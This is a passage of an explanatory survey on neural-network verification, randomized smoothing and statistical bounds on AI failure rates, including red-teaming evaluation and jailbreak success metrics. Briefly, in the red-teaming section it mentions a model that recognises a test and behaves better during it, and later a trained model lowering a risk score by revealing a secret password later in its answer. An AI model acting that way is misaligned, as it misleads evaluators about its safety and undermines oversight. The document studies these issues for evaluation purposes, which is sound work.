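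These timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with timeouts on another 6.6% of images. A wider version had 60.3%, with timeouts on 14.3%. If all the unfinished cases were robust, the totals would be 72.6% and 74.6%, so either network could be the more robust one.

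### Networks that control physical systems

A network that steers a vehicle is harder to verify because each of its outputs affects its next input. ARCH-COMP, a separate competition that doesn't rank its entrants, covers such systems. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks.

In one example, a network controls a car's acceleration when the car ahead suddenly brakes. The verifier starts from a set of possible positions and speeds and bounds the network's output over this set. It then bounds where both cars can be a tenth of a second later and repeats the calculation from the new set, 50 times. If the smallest possible gap within these bounds stays above the safe distance throughout, the controller is proven safe for those five seconds from every starting state in the set. All four tools found a proof in under four seconds of computing time.

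Any looseness in the bounds at one step enlarges the set at the next. In a spacecraft-docking benchmark, simulated flights looked stable, but the set that CORA computed grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach, another entrant, could prove the property only for half the range of starting velocities, and the full problem remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues point out that the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

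Training can make a proof much easier to find. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single states.

### How a proof can fail in practice

A verifier can allow for rounding errors by rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say its results stay sound despite rounding on ordinary processors, although the tool also uses graphics processors for large networks.

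A property can be true as stated but false once the organisers allow a small tolerance for rounding errors, in which case one tool's proof and another's counterexample are both correct. In the 2026 competition, the input of a counterexample had to lie exactly within the permitted set. If its output violated the specification only when a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ was allowed, the tool that found it got full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise a tool that had claimed a proof.

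Bugs in the verifiers are a more basic problem. SoundnessBench tests for them with properties that are all false but whose counterexamples are hard for ordinary attacks to find. In 2025, NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12 of the 50 properties, and CORA reported proofs of 18. Under the rule without tolerance, both tools earned points for these false proofs. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the benchmark.

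A similar contradiction appeared in a benchmark of 200 problems about image classifiers. Without tolerance, NNV got credit for proving 190 of the properties and α,β-CROWN for refuting 29, so at least 19 properties counted as both true and false. With tolerance, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's proofs wrong, and NNV's score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0.

A counterexample is easy to recheck, but accepting a claimed proof usually means trusting the verifier. One remedy is to prove the verifier's code correct, as Tobler and colleagues did for their certifier. The competition organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

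A correct proof can apply to a different system from the one being evaluated. In ARCH-COMP, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a safe range within half a second, while a fourth, immrax, reported that it fails. The benchmark's controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds, but immrax can only model a controller that updates continuously. The two verdicts are therefore compatible, but only the first applies to the controller in the benchmark.

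The perturbation set can also be too narrow for a proof to be useful. One VNN-COMP benchmark involves a robot's camera that moves slightly while viewing an object. In 2026 several tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof that covers only such a small movement is of little use for a robot that drives around a room.

For language, it is hard even to say which inputs the set should contain. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) separate the property people want in the real world from the property a verifier proves about a network's numerical inputs, and put question marks beside the step that connects the two. In the safeNLP benchmark, for example, small networks classify sentences, including questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers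 generated rephrasings of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting lists, and the verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these problems, producing 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. Each proof covers only the inputs in its box, and a rephrasing that the designers did not generate may fall outside it. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

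## Guarantees obtained by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough among the noisy copies, no small change to the input can change it. The method needs only the network's answers, so it works on networks of any size or design, whereas a verifier that bounds a network layer by layer needs the network's weights and a way to bound every operation in it.

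Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method as a provable defence, with a guarantee derived from differential privacy. Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee in 2019, and the difference is large in practice. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares two small classifiers that both correctly classify about 81% of CIFAR-10 photographs. At a radius of 0.05, certified accuracy is 75.75% with the newer kind of certificate and 51.65% with the privacy-based kind.

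### The theorem and why it holds

The smoothed classifier g is a new classifier built around the original network f. For an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to output after Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ has shifted every pixel value independently. Suppose the most likely class, A, has a probability of at least p_A, and every other class has at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then answers A for every altered image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

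R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The size ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so it is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. Evaluators usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, its largest possible value, which gives the binary form:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. An attacker limited to a radius of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

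The proof of the binary form fixes an alteration δ and identifies the worst classifier consistent with the vote, which returns A on a share p_A of noisy copies of x but on as few noisy copies of x + δ as possible. Moving the centre of the noise by δ makes points in that direction more likely and points in the opposite direction less likely. The worst classifier therefore returns A at the points that lose the largest proportion of their probability. These points all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

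The boundary is Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from x, and the alteration moves the centre ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations towards it. The share of votes for A is then

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with a 99% vote, an alteration of size 0.5 can reduce the share to 91% at worst, and one of size 1.0 can reduce it to 63%. Any other classifier consistent with the vote keeps at least as many votes for A, so the proof needs no assumptions about the network.

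No one can prove a larger radius from the vote alone, because the network could be the worst classifier consistent with that vote. A real network usually isn't, so its smoothed version may withstand larger changes than the certificate covers.

### Counting votes

Cohen and colleagues estimate p_A by sampling. Their program classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the leading class. It then classifies 100,000 fresh copies, which are needed because the class may have led the first batch partly by luck. It computes a lower bound on p_A from the number of votes for that class in the second batch, using an exact binomial method. If the bound is above one half, the program returns the class and a radius; otherwise it abstains.

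The number of samples limits the radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on p_A at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes and 99.9% confidence, this is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Even a classifier that gives the same answer to every image, and so tolerates any change, gets no larger radius. The limit is 1.6 with 10,000 votes and only about 2.2 with a million.

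### Conditions that are easy to overlook

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the two can behave very differently. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy was 8.4% at radius 0, where a certificate only requires that the right class wins a clear majority. Training with noise raised this to 63.4%. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues got 67% of unaltered images right at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

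Each certificate also holds only at a confidence level, usually 99.9%. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that this rules the method out for security-critical uses, and that higher confidence would take far more noisy copies. The claim about copies is overstated when the vote is lopsided. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies that all receive the same label, raising the confidence level to 99.9999% lowers the certified radius from 1.90 to 1.82, and doubling the number of copies restores it.

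Some inputs get no certificate, and the program sometimes abstains, meaning it gives no answer at all. When Cohen and colleagues used 100 votes per ImageNet image just to predict a class, their program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the program abstain often by altering an input so that the vote is close to an even split, even if the alteration is within the certified radius. In a self-driving car, failing to classify a stop sign could be as dangerous as misclassifying it.

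Finally, every answer requires many runs of the network. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation images at that speed would take over 1,500 hours. A prediction from 100 votes, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds.

### Why per-pixel limits are harder

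The certified set is a ball in ℓ2 distance, whereas many specifications let every pixel value change by up to ε. Changing all d values of an image by ε moves it an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. For a 32-by-32 colour image and ε = 8/255, this distance is 1.74, which smoothing with σ = 0.5 can certify if almost all votes agree. For the same ε, a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values and requires a radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, certifying that radius would require a σ of about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

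Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. For instance, a classifier could average each 7-by-7 block of the photograph, which would reduce the noise from 3.2 to about 0.46. But this would leave a 32-by-32 thumbnail without fine detail. Blum and colleagues warned in 2020 that random smoothing in general might be unable to certify per-pixel robustness for high-dimensional images.

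### The best certified accuracies

Most recent systems remove the noise before they classify. A diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, cleans each noisy copy. An ordinary classifier then labels each cleaned copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The theorem still applies because f can be the two networks combined.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, improved this method. The diffusion model sometimes misestimates the noise and produces a distorted image, so they searched for noise that causes especially misleading distortions and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, instead chose the noise level separately for each image. The table gives certified accuracies in per cent.

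| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.75 | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | ImageNet, radius 2.0 | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 43.0 | 32.0 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 100,000 copies; 15 s (CIFAR-10) or 110 s (ImageNet) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 62.8 | 54.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 10,000 copies |
| Sun and colleagues | 45.3 | 34.2 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | 10,000 copies per vote; 22.6 s |

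Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points, which is larger than their six-point lead over the best earlier version of the method. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, SmoothAdv, a method from 2019, is still slightly ahead with 63.4%. Results also vary between laboratories. Using similar combinations of a diffusion model and a large classifier with σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues measured 64.4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, while Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 51.6%.

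Sun and colleagues vary the noise level between images because any fixed level makes certified accuracy drop sharply at some radius. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 votes, no radius above 0.8 can be certified, so one of their CIFAR-10 classifiers falls from 35.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.75 to zero at 1.0. They prove that the noise level may vary if it stays constant within each certified ball, and they use a second smoothed network to choose the level and certify that choice. Their method takes 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for a fixed level. On ImageNet, a fixed level of 0.5 or 1.0 still does better than their method at every radius they report above zero, but no single level is best at all of these radii.

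Lin and colleagues report much higher figures, including 75.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, where Hedayatnia and colleagues reach 46.6%. Lin's method takes 0.7 seconds per image, but it draws its 100,000 samples from an approximate distribution of votes rather than using real votes. It derives that distribution by approximating the network with a linear function near the image. Its confidence bound accounts for sampling error, but not for the difference between the approximation and the network.

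That difference appears to be very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the method's reported certified accuracy at radius 0 is 85.4%, while real voting gives the 8.4% mentioned above. Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires a bound on the real vote, so it does not support these certificates.

The same comparison lists 74.0% for UCAN, another 2025 method, on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0. UCAN's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so it certifies a stretched region instead of a ball, which makes its radius hard to compare with the other methods' radii.

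### Cheaper certificates

Park and colleagues replace most of the voting with a prediction. They train a second network to estimate the vote share from the original image, then measure how much it overestimates on held-out images. Subtracting an allowance for this error gives a lower bound on p_A, and hence a radius, from one run. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of that of full voting. After about 100,000 images, the method has saved more computation than it took to prepare the second network.

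This guarantee applies to an image drawn at random from the same source as the held-out ones, so it does not cover an image that an attacker has already altered. The second network also supplies the answer, and since it is an ordinary network, an attacker may be able to induce errors in it directly.

The quick check of Zargarbashi and colleagues does cover altered images, but only on average. It approves an image if the network is confident enough on one noisy copy. To choose the confidence threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images and measure how often the check would approve an image that fails the certificate. The noise limits how much an attacker can raise the chance of approval, by the same formula as in the theorem. With σ = 0.5, the measured rate must therefore be below 2.7% to keep wrong approvals below 5% under attacks of size 0.14.

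The target gets stricter quickly as the radius grows. It is 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75, which is too low to establish with a few hundred images. With an ImageNet network called ResNet-50, the results follow this pattern:

| Radius | Certified accuracy, full certificate | Certified accuracy, cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none |

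The check needs 51 runs per image, including 50 to choose the answer, compared with 2,000 for the full procedure. If the full procedure is used whenever the check rejects an image, the average at radius 0.14 is 829 runs per image, and the share of approved images rises from 56% to 72%. The 5% limit is an average over both possible calibration sets and images, so the rate for a single set can exceed it. In one test, the rate was 5.79%.

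Other researchers avoid sampling. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use a pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers. If the lists for each class form a roughly elliptical cloud, a formula gives a certified radius for the list. Converting this into a radius for the image requires a Lipschitz bound for the pretrained network, which is often loose if the network is large. Zargarbashi and colleagues list the best LipNeXt network, which has a deterministic guarantee and needs only one run, at 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.14, about 15 points below the full smoothing certificate in their own test.

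### Smoothing for text

Smoothing also works with other kinds of noise, and *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends it to altered training labels. In text, a small number can't be added to a word, so researchers measure distance by how many words an attacker changes, and they add noise by hiding words at random. Zeng and colleagues replaced the hidden words with a mask symbol and took a majority vote over the classifier's predictions on the masked texts.

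A changed word can affect a vote only if the program leaves it visible. For a text of n words with s visible, the chance that at least one of d changed words is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. No class can gain or lose more than Δ of the vote, so with two classes the answer is safe if p_A − Δ is above one half.

For a 50-word film review with five words visible in each copy and p_A of at least 0.95, changing five words gives Δ = 0.42. Subtracting this from 0.95 leaves 0.53, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is certified. Changing six words gives Δ = 0.49 and leaves 0.46, which is too low. If each copy showed half the words, changing a single word would give Δ = 0.5, and even a unanimous vote could not be certified. The classifier therefore has to recognise the right answer from a small part of the text.

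Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a related certificate on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Certified accuracy was 84.7% against one inserted token (a word or part of a word), 60.3% against three and 14.5% against five. Their low-compute check reached 66.3%, 23.5% and 4.5% for the same numbers of inserted tokens.

The number of words changed is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" to a review can reverse its meaning, but a classifier certified against that change must still give its old answer, which is now wrong. No such certificate covers a paraphrase that changes every word but preserves the meaning.

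To stay closer to the text's meaning, *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces hidden words with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning and keeps only the largest group for the vote. Both the replacement and the grouping create problems for the proof. A synonym of a word the attacker inserted still depends on that word, so hiding the word no longer removes its influence.

Discarding copies before the vote is also risky, as *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows for Gaussian noise. If a program discards 90% of the noisy copies and 90% of the rest vote for A, the theorem applies to the 9% of all copies that were kept and voted for A. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, using the share among the kept copies gives a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting the discarded copies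 as votes for no class gives the correct radius of 0.10. CluCERT uses the share among the kept texts, so its larger certificates would need a separate proof.

A chatbot's answers do not fall into a fixed set of classes, so a judge must sort them before they can be counted. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds such a judge and smooths its verdicts, which could be "harmful" or "harmless". For the customer-service assistant, using 10,000 noisy copies of each of the 520 test prompts would require generating and judging 5.2 million answers.

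## Bounds on how often a system fails

Evaluators can bound a system's failure rate even if they can only send it inputs and read the outputs. They draw test inputs at random from a stated source, count the failures, and rule out every failure rate that would likely have produced more.

### From a clean sample to a bound

In the earlier example, 520 harmless answers from the customer-service assistant ruled out a harm rate of 1% at 99% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson bound instead fixes the confidence level and solves for the rate. With no failures among n independently drawn prompts, it is the rate U at which n harmless answers in a row would have probability α, the accepted risk of a false bound:

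(1 − U)^n = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 520 clean prompts and 95% confidence, U is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A handy approximation at this confidence level is 3/n.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of prompts the system must handle without a failure to show that the rate is below a chosen limit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates about 2,995 for a limit of 1 in 1,000, and Kaur calculates 299,572 for a limit of 1 in 100,000.

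If there are failures, the bound is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing that many or fewer equals α. A single harmful answer among the 520 would raise the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%. Evaluators also have to say what they are counting. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from this result. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The interval therefore applies to the rate per prompt, not to the chance that an individual response to a user is harmful.

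Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the limit for future images in the certified-accuracy example, is much looser here. With no failures among n prompts, its one-sided form shows only that the rate is at most

√( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

The inequality allows for the largest variance that numbers between 0 and 1 can have, as if failures were as common as successes. Rare failures have a much smaller variance. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance in the sample, and Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compares it with Hoeffding's. The formulas give these results at 95% confidence:

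| Bound | No failures in 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed for a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.57% | 299,572 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1.7% | about 861,000 |
| Hoeffding | 5.4% | about 15 billion |

The two looser bounds also work for graded scores, such as the share of a form's fields that a system misreads. Clopper-Pearson works only when each answer is a pass or a fail.

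Any of these bounds can mislead if evaluators test many systems and report only the best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches for a system prompt, or set of standing instructions, that makes a language model block attacks on another model while keeping the share it misses below a target. If 20 candidate prompts are all slightly worse than the target and each gets an independent test at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one passes by luck can be as high as 64%. The paper therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of error by the number of candidates. With a target of 1% and no missed attacks, the correction raises the number of test attacks needed per candidate from 299 to 597.

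### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur asks how well a clean result separates two hypotheses, for instance that a model's harm rate is p or that safety training has cut it to p/2. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clean result is under each:

Λ = [ (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) ]^n

By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by Λ. With 520 clean prompts and p = 1%, Λ is 0.07, so someone who began at 50% for each hypothesis should now give the higher rate a probability of 7%. With p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

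For very rare harms, Λ stays close to 1 unless n is very large. Kaur assumes that evaluators can run at most 100,000 prompts and calls a result informative if it at least halves the odds. Under these assumptions, no clean benchmark is informative about harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. If evaluators could run 10 million prompts, that threshold would fall to about 1 in 7 million.

The stakes determine how small Λ has to be. A regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a Λ of 0.01 or less. That takes 915 clean prompts for p = 1% and 92,097 for p = 0.01%.

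Kaur also calculates when observing one failure is stronger evidence than observing none. The table shows the factor by which each result multiplies the odds that the higher failure rate is the true one.

| Rates compared | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

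A single failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Below that, the failure outweighs the clean result. Kaur concludes that above it the clean result outweighs the failure, but this wording can mislead once the higher rate exceeds about 0.27%. A single failure in 520 is then also evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would usually have failed more often, and the two results differ only in strength.

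Whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all is a different question from how often it does. One failure that evaluators can reproduce shows that the model can produce the output, while a benchmark run with no failures is very little evidence that it can't.

Kaur then used prompt counts and assumed harm rates to check whether eight published evaluation suites are large enough for the claims that developers base on them. If a model's harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of finding no harmful answers below 5%, and seven of the eight have that many. If the rate is 0.1%, a suite needs about 2,995 prompts, but the largest has 2,100. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would answer all 520 AdvBench prompts without a harmful answer 59% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would do so 99.5% of the time.

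Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than bounding the rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, evaluators need about 3,679 prompts per model. The chance of detecting that drop ranged from 15% to 59% across the eight suites, and was 23% for AdvBench. These figures reflect only the suites' sizes. The smallest suite, XSTest, contains 250 safe requests and measures whether models refuse them unnecessarily, which limits its use as evidence about harm more than its size does.

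### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

Expert red teaming can provide far more information per attempt than a fixed benchmark. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-teaming campaign gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. A campaign that gets no harmful output multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one unsuccessful campaign divides the odds by 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same when the rates in question are 0.1% and 0.05%. But if q₀ is 85%, an unsuccessful campaign divides the odds by only 1.5, and even five of them have less effect than one of the better kind. If both probabilities are 90%, the campaign's failure provides no evidence at all. The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in all three cases, so it can't show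 which campaign is worth running. (Kaur chose these numbers as illustrations and did not measure them.)

Evaluators can estimate q₁ by running the campaign on a reference model known to have the harmful capability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would make an unsuccessful campaign look more reassuring than it is.

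Evaluators must also count a whole campaign of prompts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, counting them as a hundred trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

Success rate can mean different things in different studies. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that some studies try each attack once, while others try it repeatedly and count the most harmful answer. An attack that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 independent tries. Comparing one attack's one-try rate with another's 50-try rate could therefore make the weaker attack look stronger.

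### Letting a system abstain

Developers can measure a system's error rate, and they can also lower it by letting the system decline to answer when it is unsure. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose the threshold for declining so that the average loss stays below a target.

Suppose a system attaches a confidence score to each answer and gives the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. The loss is 1 if it gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. The developers run the system on n calibration questions whose correct answers they know. They then choose the lowest threshold that satisfies

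(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through 49 wrong answers.

The extra 1 allows for a wrong answer to the next question. If that question were added to the other 999, one could choose the lowest threshold at which the system gives at most 50 wrong answers to all 1,000. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new question is no more likely than any other to be among those 50, so its chance of a wrong answer is at most 5%. The actual threshold is at least as strict as this hypothetical one, and a stricter threshold never produces more wrong answers, so the 5% limit also applies to the actual threshold.

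The guarantee applies to the average over possible calibration sets as well as new questions. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical-imaging system misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system missed 9.9% of polyp pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%.

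The 5% in the earlier example is also a share of all questions, including those the system declined. If the system answers only one question in ten, half of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Users might prefer a limit on the error rate among the answers they receive. The argument above doesn't cover this, because a stricter threshold can remove right answers and leave wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail badly for losses that sometimes rise as the threshold gets stricter.

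Kotte studies this harder requirement, using 90% confidence that the error among the answers the system gives is below the target. The method starts at the strictest threshold and moves to looser ones. At each threshold, it computes an upper bound on the error among the answers that pass, and it stops the first time this bound exceeds the target. This stopping rule makes a Bonferroni correction unnecessary.

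No choice of threshold can avoid abstaining if the system makes too many mistakes. Suppose it would get a share μ of all questions wrong, and the target is α. If it answers a share a of the questions, at most αa of all questions get a wrong answer. The remaining errors must be among the 1 − a it declined, so μ ≤ αa + (1 − a), which gives

1 − a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

A system with a 42% error rate must decline at least 36% of questions to reach a 10% error rate on the ones it answers. It could decline that few only if its confidence scores perfectly separated its mistakes from its correct answers.

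Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets, in 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. At targets of up to 20%, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 combinations and the Bernstein bound 72. A method that updates its evidence one answer at a time certified 80, or 11%. None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the test data in the main run.

Most successes came from tasks where the models' error varied little. The models averaged 3% error when extracting data into a fixed format and did not need to abstain. On one question-answering dataset they averaged 80% error, and no combination got a certificate even at a 20% target. Of the 628 combinations with more variable errors, the best method certified eight. The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and larger ones made fewer errors, so today's strongest models should be able to meet stricter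 targets on the same tasks.

These certificates need calibration questions from the same source as future ones. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another, 14 of 16 runs missed the target. The certificates also need correct labels. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found that systems that translate questions into database queries had error rates of 20.0% and 17.2% by experts' judgement, even though their certificates set a limit of 10%.

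Other researchers are extending abstention to systems that act or keep learning. *CORA* (2026) uses it to limit how often an agent that operates a phone takes harmful actions. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) bound the error among the released answers of a model that keeps changing, up to a margin that shrinks as answers accumulate.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

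If a system passes all 1,000 test prompts, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is still about 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the risk of rarer failures by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

A single answer to a request shows little about how often a system fails on it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. When the model chose the most likely next word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

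Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They plot the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, it is multiplied by the same two thirds each time the prompts become ten times rarer, so the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 is a probability of at least about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%.

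To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 100,000 prompts asking for information about each of 19 dangerous substances or pathogens. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would respond with one particular sentence containing the information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest value of this probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

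The straight-line method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The straight-line method's average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that were not within a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

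A smaller test used full answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. The forecasts predicted 75% of the cases in which some prompt's elicitation probability would rise above one half. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while a deployed model may receive billions of prompts.

The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, shows that under broad conditions the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, by analogy with the way language models improve during training. They then argue, correctly, that a Gumbel distribution's upper tail is close to a straight line on their plot. But the tail can bend even if the Gumbel type is the right choice, because many other distributions also have maxima that approach that type. One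 is the bell curve, whose own tail bends on this plot.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) add in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the sample must include the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A sample of 44 prompts usually contained no such attack, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. They also used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

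Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make the forecasts more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But a model trained against a risk score might lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. They checked for this in sampled answers from two trained models and found no leaks.

Measuring elicitation probabilities takes many sampled answers when harmful ones are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access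 to the model's weights, and it estimates the probability without giving a guaranteed upper limit. If the unsafe version almost never gives some kind of harmful answer that the original does give, a sample can miss it.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of building an unsafe version. They repeatedly shift effort to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in failure.

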